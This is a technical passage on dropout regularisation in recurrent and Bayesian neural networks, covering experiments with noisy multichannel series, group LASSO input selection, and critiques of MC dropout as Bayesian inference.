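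A linear model shows how the two input masks affect the weights. Suppose a network adds up the T readings of each channel and predicts from a weighted sum of these totals, with weight vⱼ on channel j. As in linear regression, input dropout adds a penalty equal to the variance that the masks cause. For each training sequence, this penalty is

((1 − q)/q) Σⱼ vⱼ² Σₜ xⱼₜ² with new masks at every step,

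((1 − q)/q) Σⱼ vⱼ² (Σₜ xⱼₜ)² with one mask per sequence.

A steady channel keeps one value throughout a sequence, while a rapid channel has readings that are independent from step to step. Both have mean zero and variance 1 across the data, and all channels are uncorrelated. Drawing a new mask at each step multiplies the steady channel's least-squares weight by T/(T + (1 − q)/q) and the rapid channel's by q. Using a shared mask multiplies both by q. The table gives these factors for a day of hourly readings (T = 24) and q = 0.8.

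| Mask | Steady channel | Rapid channel |
|---|---|---|
| New input mask at every step | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| One input mask per sequence | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| New mask at every step on the updates of 100 cells | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Drawing a new input mask at each step thus favours steady channels, because the effects of dropping their values largely cancel out when summed over the steps. This helps when the signal is steady and the noise changes rapidly. It does not help, or does harm, when the informative channel changes rapidly or the irrelevant channels drift slowly, as many economic and weather series do. A mask shared across steps shrinks every channel equally, as input dropout does with tabular data, and neither kind of mask sets any weight to zero.

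The last row of the table assumes that 100 linear cells share the prediction equally, which minimises the penalty. Their random losses then largely cancel, making the penalty 100 times weaker than with new input masks. Even the rapid channel keeps 99.8 per cent of its weight. A real LSTM is not linear, but the example gives little reason to expect recurrent dropout in a wide network to suppress noise channels indirectly.

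An experiment by Gal and Ghahramani suggests the same. They trained LSTMs to predict the scores of film reviews from 200-word passages in a collection of 5,000 reviews. When they did not mask any words, stronger recurrent dropout made overfitting worse. They suggest this happened because dropout was not regularising the word vectors, which form a very large layer of input weights. When they also masked half of the words, stronger recurrent dropout reduced overfitting. In the main comparison on these reviews, their method had the lowest error at the end of training, but a network without dropout had an even lower error if training stopped after the second pass through the data.

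### Evidence from series with many channels

A direct test of recurrent dropout would add irrelevant channels to a set of series, keep the input masks fixed and vary only the recurrent dropout. Three studies, of music, hospital patients and financial markets, come closer to this than language modelling studies do, but none uses this design.

Ognawala and Bayer (2014), in *Regularizing Recurrent Networks*, trained simple tanh networks, not LSTMs, to predict the next notes in four collections of music. Each time step has 88 channels, one for each possible note. They dropped recurrent weights, drawing a new mask either at each step or once per sequence. For each method and collection, they tried 50 combinations of training settings. The table gives the average error on new pieces (lower is better).

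| Method | Bach chorales | Folk tunes | Piano music | MuseData (classical) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regularisation, careful starting weights | 8.58 | 3.43 | 7.58 | 6.99 |
| Recurrent weights dropped anew at each step | 8.48 | 3.49 | 7.65 | 7.98 |
| Recurrent weights dropped once per sequence | 8.55 | 3.57 | 7.67 | 8.00 |
| L1 or L2 penalty | 8.83 | 3.70 | 7.78 | 8.62 |
| Fast dropout | 8.01 | 3.09 | 7.39 | 6.75 |

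Recurrent dropout helped slightly on the chorales and hurt on the other three collections, most of all on MuseData. On the chorales, the best network with new masks dropped 92 per cent of its recurrent weights at each step, so it probably made little use of its memory. Fast dropout, which replaces the random masks with a Gaussian approximation, did best on every collection. It covers the input weights as well as the recurrent ones, but it also differs from the other methods in other ways, so the table does not show that masking the inputs caused the improvement. All 88 channels are also part of the target, so this test does not include many useless channels.

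*Learning to Diagnose with LSTM Recurrent Neural Networks* (Lipton, Elkan and colleagues, 2015) uses noisier data, from 10,401 stays in a children's intensive care unit. The data cover 13 measurements, such as heart rate, blood pressure and blood glucose, resampled to one value per hour. A two-layer LSTM had to recognise 128 diagnoses. The score is the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the network ranks a randomly chosen correct diagnosis above a randomly chosen wrong one.

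The LSTM scored 0.824 without dropout and 0.838 with half of the units dropped between layers. Having the network predict the diagnoses at every hour, instead of only at the end, helped slightly more (0.843), and combining the two raised the score to 0.856. A feedforward network with 143 features designed by experts scored 0.855. The effect of dropout is hard to separate from the effect of network size, because the networks with dropout had 128 cells per layer and those without it had 64. Lipton and colleagues chose both sizes using held-out data and credit dropout with making the larger one usable.

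Lipton and colleagues did not drop any recurrent connections, and doctors consider all 13 measurements useful. The data do contain a different kind of input noise. Some patients had no readings at all for a measurement, and the researchers filled the gap with a normal value. Using one input mask per sequence would imitate this loss of a whole channel, but they did not try it.

Dixon's order-book network comes closest to the setting in which people recommend dropout against noise. Its 32 inputs describe prices, volumes and orders at five levels on each side of the market, and the next price movement depends on them only weakly. Dixon's equations apply the same random input mask at all ten time steps, so dropout removes whole input channels and does not affect the recurrent connections. On one test set, the recurrent network had an F1 score of 0.153 for downward movements, compared with 0.121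 for a feedforward network and 0.116 for logistic regression with combined L1 and L2 penalties. F1 combines the share of predicted movements that were real with the share of real movements that were predicted, and a perfect score is 1.

These comparisons vary the model and the inputs but not the dropout rate, so it is unclear whether dropout contributed to the result. The "white noise" row in Dixon's results is a classifier that guesses at random, not a test with added noise inputs. Dixon also varied the sequence length. The average F1 score for downward movements rose from 0.089 with one time step to 0.165 with ten, then fell to 0.118 with 100. Older readings seem to have acted as noise, and shortening the sequence was a simple way to remove them.

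### Group LASSO on an LSTM's inputs

A penalty on the input weights is a more direct way to remove irrelevant channels than recurrent dropout. *Neural Granger Causality* (2018) uses such a penalty to find which series in a collection help predict which others. One series Granger-causes another if its past improves the forecast of the other's future. This does not establish that changing the first series would change the second.

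For an LSTM, the method applies group LASSO to each input series. Each group contains all the weights from one series to the three gates and the candidate update, which is 400 weights for an LSTM with 100 cells. When all of them are zero, the series cannot affect the memory at any time step. The recurrent weights need no penalty because they only carry information that has already entered the LSTM.

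Because an LSTM uses the same input weights at every step, this penalty can remove a series but cannot show how far back a remaining series has influence. For feedforward networks, which have separate weights for each past reading, *Neural Granger Causality* instead uses nested groups of weights to select both the relevant series and the relevant time lags.

The method was accurate on simulated data with known answers, both from linear series and from the nonlinear Lorenz-96 system, a simplified model of the atmosphere. In Lorenz-96, each variable's rate of change depends only on itself and three neighbours, however many variables there are. Most inputs are therefore irrelevant to any one forecast once the relevant ones are known, as in the sparse problems where LASSO works well on tabular data. The simulations test channel selection, which the recurrent dropout experiments do not. The usual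 limits of group LASSO still apply, including that it shrinks informative inputs and that λ is hard to choose.

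## In what sense is dropout Bayesian?

Gal and Ghahramani's rule of one mask per sequence comes from a more general Bayesian argument that training with dropout and an L2 penalty approximates averaging over many plausible sets of weights. This averaging can make a network less overconfident, but the standard argument treats informative and uninformative inputs alike.

### Prior, posterior and predictive average

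Ordinary training picks a single set of weights. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over all possible weights W instead. The prior, p(W), describes which weights are plausible before anyone has seen the data. The likelihood, p(D | W), is the probability of the training targets D if the weights are W. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior:

p(W | D) = p(D | W) · p(W) / p(D),

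where p(D), known as the evidence, is the average likelihood under the prior. To predict the target y for a new input x, the network averages its predictions over the posterior:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, W) p(W | D) dW.

In a linear model with uncorrelated columns of mean square 1, the posterior has a simple formula. If each weight has a Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance 1/l², its posterior is Gaussian with

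mean = zⱼ · n/(n + σ²l²) and variance = σ²/(n + σ²l²),

where zⱼ is the least-squares weight. With 100 examples, σ = 1, l = 1 and a least-squares weight of 0.5, the posterior mean is 0.495 and the standard deviation is 0.10.

Neural networks have no such formula. The evidence is an integral over all the weights, and the first layer of the 1,000-input network described earlier contributes 256,000 dimensions. Sampling from the posterior is possible but extremely slow. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which simulates a particle sliding over the posterior's surface. A single sample can take tens of thousands of passes through the training data, and they spread the work over 512 specialised processors.

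According to *Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021), the standard procedure is to give every weight a Gaussian prior with mean zero and the same variance. The negative logarithm of this prior is proportional to the sum of squared weights, so ordinary training with an L2 penalty finds the single most probable set of weights, the MAP (maximum a posteriori) solution. A Bayesian network instead averages predictions over the posterior distribution of the weights.

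### Variational inference

Variational inference replaces the posterior with the closest member of a simpler family of distributions. It measures closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(a ‖ p), which is the average of log(a(W)/p(W)) when W follows the distribution a. The divergence is zero when a and p are the same and positive otherwise.

Computing the divergence from the posterior directly would require the evidence. An identity avoids this:

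log p(D) = {average of log p(D | W) under a − KL(a ‖ prior)} + KL(a ‖ posterior).

The left side does not depend on *a*, so increasing the part in braces, the evidence lower bound, reduces the divergence of *a* from the posterior by the same amount. The bound's first term measures how well the weights fit the data when they are drawn from *a*, and its second subtracts the divergence of *a* from the prior. The modeller can estimate both without knowing the posterior.

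### From a random mask to dropout training

Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, chose a family of distributions that turns this procedure into dropout. For each layer,

W = M · diag(z),

where M is a matrix of adjustable weights and each zⱼ is 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise. Column j of M holds the outgoing weights of input or unit j, so a zero in the mask removes all of them together. If an input has outgoing weights (0.3, 0.4) in M and q is 0.8, its weights under a are (0.3, 0.4) with probability 0.8 and (0, 0) with probability 0.2. Training adjusts M, while q stays fixed.

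In the data term, if the target has Gaussian noise of variance σ², the log-likelihood of example i is −(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)²/(2σ²) plus a constant, where ŷᵢ is the prediction. Averaging this over every possible mask would take far too long, but a single random mask per example gives an unbiased estimate of the average. Dropout training already uses the gradient of this estimate, up to a constant factor.

The divergence from the prior has two parts. One is the average of −log p(W). With a Gaussian prior of variance 1/l², this equals l²/2 times the average squared length of each column, plus a constant. Since column j equals mⱼ with probability q and zero otherwise, the average is

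(q l²/2) · ‖mⱼ‖².

The other part is minus the entropy of a, where entropy measures how spread out the distribution is. A distribution concentrated on two points has no density, so Gal and Ghahramani blurred each point into a very narrow Gaussian. In a wide layer the two Gaussians hardly overlap, which makes the entropy almost independent of mⱼ, so they treated it as a constant. This constant grows without limit as the blur shrinks to zero. They acknowledged the problem and proposed a blur as small as a computer's rounding error, which keeps the constant finite.

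Multiplying the whole objective by σ²/n gives

(1/2n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² + λ Σⱼ ‖mⱼ‖², with λ = qσ²l²/(2n).

This is the usual objective for dropout with an L2 penalty. The same steps work for classification, with log loss in place of squared error.

The derivation assumes dropout before every layer of weights, including the first. If a network drops only its hidden units, as many do, it has a single estimate of each first-layer weight instead of a distribution, so even the Bayesian argument provides no averaging over the weights applied to the inputs.

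### The link to Gaussian processes

Gal and Ghahramani described dropout as an approximation to a deep Gaussian process. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. Its covariance function determines how closely the values at two inputs vary together. They used

k(x, x′) = average of φ(w·x + b) · φ(w·x′ + b) over random w and b,

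where φ is the network's nonlinear function. Replacing the full average with an average over K random draws of w and b turns the process into a network with K hidden units. Each draw supplies the incoming weights and constant of one unit, and the output weights are independent Gaussians. Feeding one such process into another gives a deep Gaussian process and, after the same replacement, a deeper network.

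Gal and Ghahramani therefore bring in the Gaussian process when they choose the model whose posterior they want to approximate. It also lets us interpret l as a length-scale, with a larger l favouring functions that vary more slowly. But the steps from the mask to the L2 penalty use only the finite network with Gaussian priors. Gal and Ghahramani note that the result can also be read as variational inference in a Bayesian neural network, without any Gaussian process. *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning* (2026) restates the argument in this simpler form.

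### Predictions with MC dropout

If the masks represent uncertainty about the weights, the modeller should keep them on when making predictions. MC dropout runs the trained network T times on the same input, with new masks each time, to get predictions ŷ₁ to ŷ_T. The predictive mean and variance are approximately

mean = (1/T) Σₜ ŷₜ

variance = σ² + (1/T) Σₜ ŷₜ² − mean².

The variance combines the noise in the target, σ², with the disagreement between passes. Rearranging the formula for λ gives the noise variance, or its inverse, the precision τ:

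σ² = 2nλ/(q l²) and τ = 1/σ² = q l²/(2nλ).

For example, with 1,000 training examples, λ = 0.0001, q = 0.8 and l = 1, the noise variance is 0.25. If five passes predict 1.9, 2.3, 2.0, 1.6 and 2.2, their mean is 2.0 and their variance is 0.06. The predictive variance is the sum of the two variances, 0.31, which comes mostly from the noise term. If the predictive distribution is roughly Gaussian, the 95 per cent interval is about 0.9 to 3.1. This example uses five passes for simplicity, but Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 for their plots and found that ten gave a reasonable estimate of the mean.

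The formula is easy to misuse. It assumes a loss with the factor 1/2n. If the software minimises the plain mean squared error instead, the same λ implies half the noise variance. Doubling the number of examples without changing λ doubles the implied noise variance, although the noise in the data has not changed. Layers with different keep probabilities also need different penalties to imply the same noise variance. If q is 0.8 for the inputs and 0.5 for the hidden units, using the same λ and l for both layers implies a noise variance of 0.25 from the first and 0.40 from the second.

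### The regression tests

Gal and Ghahramani tested MC dropout on ten regression datasets with 308 to 515,345 examples and 4 to 90 inputs. Following an earlier study by Hernández-Lobato and Adams, they used networks with one hidden layer of 50 units for most datasets. They compared MC dropout with Graves's variational method, which uses a separate Gaussian for each weight, and with probabilistic backpropagation, Hernández-Lobato and Adams's method. For most datasets, they averaged results over 20 random training-test splits.

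They set the dropout rate, 1 − q, to 0.05 or 0.005 because the networks were small. At a rate of 0.005, about 78 per cent of passes drop none of the 50 hidden units. They chose the noise precision by its performance on held-out data, then used the formula to set the weight decay. For most datasets l was 0.01, which gives each first-layer weight a prior standard deviation of 100, so the prior did little to keep the weights small.

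The table shows the root mean squared test error on five of the datasets. The last column is for MC dropout with ten times as much training.

| Dataset | Examples | Inputs | Graves's method | Probabilistic backpropagation | MC dropout | MC dropout, longer training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing | 506 | 13 | 4.32 | 3.01 | 2.97 | 2.80 |
| Concrete strength | 1,030 | 8 | 7.19 | 5.67 | 5.23 | 4.81 |
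| Energy efficiency | 768 | 8 | 2.65 | 1.80 | 1.66 | 1.09 |
| Protein structure | 45,730 | 9 | 4.84 | 4.73 | 4.36 | 4.27 |
| Yacht resistance | 308 | 6 | 6.89 | 1.02 | 1.11 | 0.72 |

MC dropout had or tied for the lowest error on every dataset except the yacht data. It also had the best log-likelihood on all ten datasets, meaning it gave the true targets the highest probability density on average. These were strong results in 2016 for a method that needed almost no new code.

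These results are weaker evidence that the Bayesian averaging caused the improvement. On the Boston data, Gal and Ghahramani repeated the experiment without dropout. The error rose only from 2.97 to 3.07, with a standard error of 0.19 for the dropout result, and the log-likelihood fell from −2.46 to −2.59. The network without dropout, whose only uncertainty was a constant noise variance, therefore did almost as well as probabilistic backpropagation, which had a log-likelihood of −2.57. On the energy data, training for longer reduced the error four times as much as switching from probabilistic backpropagation to MC dropout did. None of the datasets tests resistance to irrelevant inputs, since the one with 90 inputs has more than half a million examples.

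Gal and Ghahramani also trained deep networks on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide and used them to extrapolate. The spread between passes grew with distance from the data in ReLU networks but stayed bounded in tanh networks. *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation* (Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik, 2025) reports a nearly constant spread in small ReLU networks, even across a gap in the training data where a Gaussian process and a sampled Bayesian network both became less certain.

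### Why recurrent networks get one mask per sequence

A recurrent network uses the same weights at every time step, so the likelihood of a whole sequence depends on a single draw of W. To estimate the data term, the modeller therefore draws W once per sequence. Drawing W means drawing a mask, so the mask must also stay fixed throughout the sequence. A new mask at every step would correspond to a different model, in which the weights change over time.

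Gal and Ghahramani point out that the older view of dropout as an average over many networks does not lead to this rule, because one could define the ensemble with either fixed or changing masks. The rule does follow from the Bayesian argument, once the modeller treats the weights as the uncertain quantities.

The Bayesian argument does not, however, settle whether an LSTM's gates should have separate weight matrices, each with its own mask, or share one large matrix and one mask. Without dropout, the two versions make identical predictions, but with dropout they lead to different approximations of the posterior. The argument also explains the purpose of the L2 penalty, which represents the prior. Zaremba and colleagues used no such penalty, whereas Gal and Ghahramani found that its strength greatly affected the test error for film reviews.

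### Gaussian dropout and the log-uniform prior

Kingma, Salimans and Welling (2015), in *Variational Dropout and the Local Reparameterization Trick*, started from a different kind of noise. Gaussian dropout multiplies each input or unit by a random number with mean 1 and variance

α = (1 − q)/q,

instead of by zero or 1/q. The two kinds of noise have the same mean and variance. In the version with independent noise on each weight, the approximate posterior of a weight with mean θ is a Gaussian with variance αθ².

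Gaussian dropout has no L2 penalty, so its Bayesian interpretation holds only if the divergence from the prior does not depend on θ. Kingma and colleagues showed that only the log-uniform prior, which spreads probability evenly over log |w|, has this property. Under this prior, a weight is as likely to have a size between 0.001 and 0.01 as between 0.1 and 1. Multiplying a weight by a constant only shifts log |w|, which leaves an even spread unchanged. The prior's density in w is proportional to 1/|w|, so its total probability is infinite unless the range of weights is limited.

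Because the divergence still depends on α, the amount of noise can be learned during training. In variational dropout, Kingma and colleagues extended the method to learn a separate α for each layer, unit or weight by maximising the evidence lower bound. They capped α at 1, equivalent to a dropout rate of 0.5, because training got stuck at larger values. On handwritten digits and small colour photographs, the learned rates matched or outperformed fixed ones, especially in small networks, where the learned noise was lower. Dividing the divergence term by three improved the results further, but the objective is then no longer a lower bound on the evidence.

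With a fixed α, this version doesn't favour informative inputs any more than the first did, because every weight has the same prior and the same relative noise. Learned noise levels could in principle differ between inputs, but the cap prevented training from dropping any input entirely.

### What the argument implies for uninformative inputs

An ideal prior for a table with many irrelevant columns would assign high probability to most columns having no effect. The standard derivation instead gives every first-layer weight the same prior variance, 1/l², so only the data can distinguish the inputs.

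In the earlier linear example, with 1,000 examples and five informative columns out of 500, exact Bayesian inference with such a prior does no better than input dropout. The posterior mean multiplies every least-squares weight by the same factor, which is 0.71 at the best l of 20. Input dropout at its best keep probability gives exactly the same weights, and therefore the same excess risk of 0.36. LASSO's excess risk was 0.07.

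Averaging over the posterior does not change a linear model's mean prediction, but it does increase the predictive variance. Each weight has a posterior variance of 1/1,400, so for a typical new example the 500 columns together add 0.36 to the predictive variance, which matches the actual excess risk. The exact Bayesian model is no more accurate than ridge regression, but its uncertainty is about right.

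MC dropout assigns too much of the uncertainty to the informative weights. With q = 0.8, the standard deviation of each weight is always half its mean, so it is 0.2 for an informative weight of 0.4 and 0.012 for a noise weight of 0.024. The exact posterior gives 0.027 for both. The masks add about 0.28 to the predictive variance, which is not far from the actual excess risk of 0.37. But more than 70 per cent of that added variance comes from the five informative columns, while most of the real error comes from the other 495.

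Rotational invariance extends part of this result to nonlinear networks. As in the proof for gradient descent, rotating the inputs and the first-layer weights together does not change the network's outputs. The rotation also leaves a Gaussian prior with equal variances unchanged, so the predictive average stays the same. Ng's lower bound therefore applies to exact Bayesian inference in a network with this prior and a fully connected first layer.

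Exact Bayesian averaging can even make uninformative inputs more harmful. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, considered an input that is zero in every training example, such as a corner pixel in images of digits. The data contain no information about its weights, so their posterior equals their prior. If the input is nonzero in new data, the network multiplies it by weights drawn at random from that prior, whereas the MAP solution sets the weights to zero and ignores the input. In one test on heavily pixelated photographs, the Bayesian average was right 44 per cent of the time and the MAP solution 69 per cent.

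The same happens along any direction in which the training inputs do not vary, and a table with more columns than rows always has such directions. Consistent with this, Izmailov and colleagues found that Bayesian networks could do worse than MAP on very small datasets. MC dropout is a cruder approximation, but it largely avoids this problem because its training is so close to ordinary MAP training.

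Izmailov and colleagues proposed a prior with little variance along directions in which the inputs hardly vary. It made Bayesian networks more robust to corrupted images, but it ignores the targets, so an irrelevant input with ordinary variance gets as loose a prior as an informative one. The spike-and-slab priors in *Informative Bayesian Neural Network Priors for Weak Signals* (2020) give each input some probability of having no effect. The zeros in a dropout mask look similar, but the modeller fixes their probability in advance, and the data cannot raise it for an irrelevant input.

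## Does the Bayesian interpretation hold up?

Researchers, including some who helped develop the Bayesian argument for dropout, have criticised it since 2016. Most object that a random mask is a poor approximation of a real posterior. For noisy inputs, however, the most important finding is that a nearly exact posterior made networks less robust to noise than ordinary training did in some tests.

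### Uncertainty that does not shrink with data

A posterior should get narrower as data accumulate. Suppose a model has a single weight, whose true value is 1, and an input x that is always 1 or −1. The noise in the target has a standard deviation of 1. With a very wide prior, the exact posterior after n examples has a standard deviation of 1/√n, which falls from 0.32 with 10 examples to 0.01 with 10,000.

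With dropout, the weight is m with probability q and zero otherwise. When the mask removes the input, the prediction is zero whatever m is, so only the other passes affect training. The best m is therefore the least-squares weight, which is close to 1. With q = 0.8, the weight has a mean of 0.8 over the masks and a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.4, whether there are 10 examples or 10,000. One pass in five uses a weight of zero, which for the larger dataset is 100 posterior standard deviations from the true weight.

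Ian Osband raised this objection in 2016. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, stated it as a lemma that copying the whole dataset any number of times leaves the dropout distribution unchanged. This is because dropout training minimises an average loss plus a penalty, and copying every example equally does not change the average. This is a serious flaw in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trying actions and needs to know which ones it has tried too rarely.

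The lemma assumes a fixed penalty. Gal and Ghahramani's formula makes λ proportional to 1/n, but this does not solve the problem. If the weight has a Gaussian prior of variance 1, the best m is about n/(n + 1), so the spread rises with more data, from 0.36 with 10 examples to 0.40 with 10,000.

### Tuning or learning the dropout rate

The usual reply is that q should depend on the data. In the one-weight model, tuning q for accuracy works very well. The excess risk is q²/n + (1 − q)², which is lowest at q = n/(n + 1). The standard deviation is then 0.29 with 10 examples and 0.01 with 10,000, almost the same as for the exact posterior.

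This does not hold when many weights share one q. In the earlier example with 500 columns, dropout gave the informative weights far too much uncertainty, and tuning the shared q does not fix that.

Searching for the best q is also expensive in a large network, especially if each layer needs its own. Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017), in *Concrete Dropout*, learn it by gradient descent along with the weights. For a layer with K inputs or units, they use the divergence from the prior,

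(q l²/2) · Σⱼ ‖mⱼ‖² − K · H(q), where H(q) = −q log q − (1 − q) log(1 − q).

The original derivation could omit H(q) because q was fixed. H(q) is largest at q = 0.5, so this term favours a dropout rate of 0.5. This effect is stronger in wide layers, and weaker with large datasets because the training objective divides the divergence by n.

Gradient descent cannot adjust q through a mask of zeros and ones, because a small change in q usually leaves the mask as it was. Gal and colleagues therefore use a smooth substitute, the Concrete distribution. For each unit, they draw a random number u between 0 and 1 and remove the fraction

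S([log((1 − q)/q) + log(u/(1 − u))] / 0.1)

of its output, where S is the S-shaped logistic function. With q = 0.8, u = 0.5 removes almost nothing, u = 0.9 removes almost everything, and only values near 0.8 give something in between.

*Deep Insights*, a chapter of Yarin Gal's doctoral thesis, proves that in linear regression the learned dropout rate approaches zero as n grows. This answers the objection in the limit, but the rate can fall much too fast. In the one-weight model with a very wide prior, the learned q satisfies log(q/(1 − q)) = n/2. The table compares the resulting standard deviations when the least-squares weight is 1.

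| Examples | Exact posterior | Dropout, q = 0.8 | Dropout, q tuned for accuracy | Dropout, learned q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

Learning the dropout rate therefore leads to underestimating uncertainty instead of overestimating it. Osband and colleagues point out that Concrete Dropout has no guarantee on how quickly the approximation improves or how far it is from exact Bayesian inference.

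In wide networks, the learned dropout rates can stay high even with many training examples. Gal and colleagues trained networks with three hidden layers of 1,024 units on data from the line y = 2x + 8 plus noise. The learned rates were near 0.5 in every layer with 10 examples and between 0.2 and 0.4 with 10,000. The predictions still varied less between forward passes as the number of examples grew, presumably because the effects of dropping individual units partly cancel in such wide layers.

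Concrete Dropout gave the test targets a higher likelihood than hand-tuned dropout on four of nine standard regression datasets and a lower one on the other five. This comparison uses the version that estimated the noise level most thoroughly. Gal and colleagues also tested the method on labelling the pixels of road scenes, scored by how well the predicted regions overlap the true ones. A network without dropout scored 65.8, and one with hand-tuned dropout scored 67.1 with the masks off at prediction time. Averaging over masks raised the second score to 67.2, and Concrete Dropout with averaging reached 67.4. Concrete Dropout also improved the match between the network's confidence and its accuracy. But 1.3 of the 1.6 points gained in overlap came from training with dropout, which needs no Bayesian explanation.

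Learning the rate also relies on the evidence lower bound being a good guide to how well the network predicts. *Deep Insights* reports that the bound tracked test likelihood closely at two assumed noise levels. At a third, the bound was highest at a dropout rate of 0.5, but the network predicted better without dropout. One explanation in the chapter is that q is part of the model rather than the approximation. Bounds for different values of q would then refer to different models, so the highest bound would not identify the best approximation.

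Concrete Dropout doesn't separate useful inputs from useless ones if the whole input layer shares one rate. On the regression datasets, the learned rate for the inputs always fell to almost zero, which effectively switched input dropout off. The same happened on handwritten digits once the training set was large enough.

### A posterior that does not exist

A more basic problem with Gaussian dropout comes from its log-uniform prior. *Variational Gaussian Dropout is not Bayesian* (2017) first made this argument, and Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2018) developed it in *Variational Bayesian dropout*. Ghahramani had co-written the original Bayesian argument for ordinary dropout.

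The log-uniform prior has density C/|w|, so its mass between ε and 1 is C · log(1/ε), which grows without limit as ε approaches zero. The posterior is a probability distribution only if the likelihood cancels this growth. It usually doesn't, because the data still have a positive likelihood when one weight is zero, so the posterior's total mass is infinite. The proof requires only that the likelihood be continuous and positive at zero for at least one weight, which is true of standard networks.

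Restricting the weights to a finite range makes the posterior exist, but the results then depend on the range. Hron and colleagues illustrate this with a logistic regression that has one weight and one observation, x = 1 with label 1. If the weight's absolute value can lie between 0.01 and 100, their formula gives a posterior mean of about 11. If the range is 0.001 to 1,000, the mean is about 72. Widening the range in other ways can make the mean approach zero or any positive number. Using the finite range of numbers on a computer does not solve the problem, because the answer would then depend on the number format.

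Hron and colleagues therefore reinterpret the method as maximum likelihood with a penalty. The penalty is still well behaved because it depends only on the ratio of a weight's squared mean to its variance and increases with that ratio. Training can still give good predictions and even sparse networks, but the uncertainty estimates lose their usual meaning, and Hron and colleagues class the sparsity as non-Bayesian, like LASSO's.

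*Variational Bayesian Dropout with a Hierarchical Prior* (2018) responds by replacing the log-uniform prior with a proper two-level one, which keeps the divergence finite. It presents the result as a full Bayesian interpretation of Gaussian dropout. The new prior avoids the infinite posterior, but it changes the model, so it does not fix the original derivation.

### An infinite divergence and its repair

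Ordinary dropout uses a proper Gaussian prior, but its masks create a different problem. They put all of dropout's probability on a finite set of weight vectors, and the Gaussian gives that set zero probability. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions is therefore infinite or, in Hron and colleagues' stricter terms, undefined, so variational inference has no finite divergence to minimise.

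Gal and Ghahramani's blur avoids this. As an alternative, *Deep Insights* restricts the weights to a fine grid, such as the numbers a computer can represent. If the modeller also uses the bound to choose l, a small enough blur leads to an extremely large l, and the model ignores the data.

Hron and colleagues proved that blurring and the grid lead to the same objective. As the blur shrinks or the grid becomes finer, the divergence separates into two parts. One grows without limit but is the same for every candidate distribution of the same type, so subtracting it does not affect the comparison between them. The other is the average of

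log(a(W)/p(W)),

where W follows the dropout distribution a, a(W) is the probability of a single point, and p(W) is a density. They call this the quasi-KL divergence. Its gradients with respect to the weights are the same as those of existing dropout training, so the repair does not require any change to the software.

Hron and colleagues tested quasi-KL by using it to approximate a two-dimensional Gaussian with one confined to a line. The best line ran along the direction of greatest variance, as in principal component analysis. But quasi-KL lacks some useful properties of the ordinary KL divergence. Its minimum need not be zero, and the resulting objective is not a lower bound on the evidence, so it may be a poor way to choose the prior. They suggest that this is why users of MC dropout usually have to set l on held-out data. They leave open whether minimising quasi-KL gives a good approximation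 to the posterior.

### Uncertainty between clusters of data

A good approximation should also be less certain where there are no data. *Pathologies of Factorised Gaussian and MC Dropout Posteriors in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Foong et al., 2019) found that MC dropout cannot both fit separate clusters of data confidently and become less certain in the gap between them. Approximations that give each weight its own independent Gaussian have the same problem.

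A short calculation shows why for a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units and dropout on those units. If unit k has output φₖ(x) and outgoing weight vₖ, the variance of the prediction over the masks is

q(1 − q) Σₖ vₖ² φₖ(x)².

Along any line through input space, each φₖ is zero on one side of some point and rises in a straight line on the other. Its square is therefore convex, meaning that the curve between any two points never rises above the straight line joining them, and the same is true of the sum. If the standard deviation is 0.1 at two clusters, it is at most 0.1 everywhere between them, however wide the gap. Djupskås and colleagues found a nearly constant spread across such a gap. This limit does not apply to deeper networks, but nothing in dropout training ensures that they become less certain in the right places.

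### A finite set of networks

*Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* (Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues, 2021) compared several approximations on a problem whose exact posterior has a formula. The model was a weighted sum of ten fixed functions, and the data came from such a sum plus noise with standard deviation 0.25. Dropout on ten weights gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible weight vectors. None was the true one, so the dropout distribution gave the true model zero probability. The divergence from the exact posterior was infinite for MC dropout, 3.2 for independent Gaussians and 0.8 for the most flexible Gaussian approximation tested.

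Zero probability for the exact truth is not a strong objection on its own, because any finite collection of sampled networks has the same defect, even one drawn from the exact posterior. The positions of the 1,024 points are a bigger problem. Training chooses one vector of weights, and the other points are copies of it with some entries set to zero, so their arrangement does not follow the shape of the posterior. MC dropout produces many separate peaks even when the posterior has only one, and a single trained vector cannot represent both peaks of a posterior that has two.

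Le Folgoc and colleagues suggest interpreting dropout as a different model, in which every weight has an on/off switch and the prior probability of "on" is q. Bayesian inference would then use the data to update the probability that each switch is on. MC dropout instead keeps drawing the switches from the prior.

### Calibration on shifted data

MC dropout could still be useful if its probabilities were well calibrated, which does not require an accurate posterior. A calibrated classifier is right, for example, on 80 per cent of the predictions it makes with 80 per cent confidence. Staying calibrated is harder under distribution shift, when new data come from a different distribution from the training data.

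The best-known comparison, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues, 2019), tested several methods on images, text and advertising data. Calibration got worse for every method as the shift increased, and deep ensembles did best on most measures. A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several networks trained separately from different random starting weights. Izmailov and colleagues cite this study as evidence that MC dropout also performs well on shifted data.

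*Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) notes that several later comparisons found methods that beat MC dropout. It adds that MC dropout is slow when a device cannot run the passes in parallel. MC dropout is therefore not always fast to run, even though it needs little new code.

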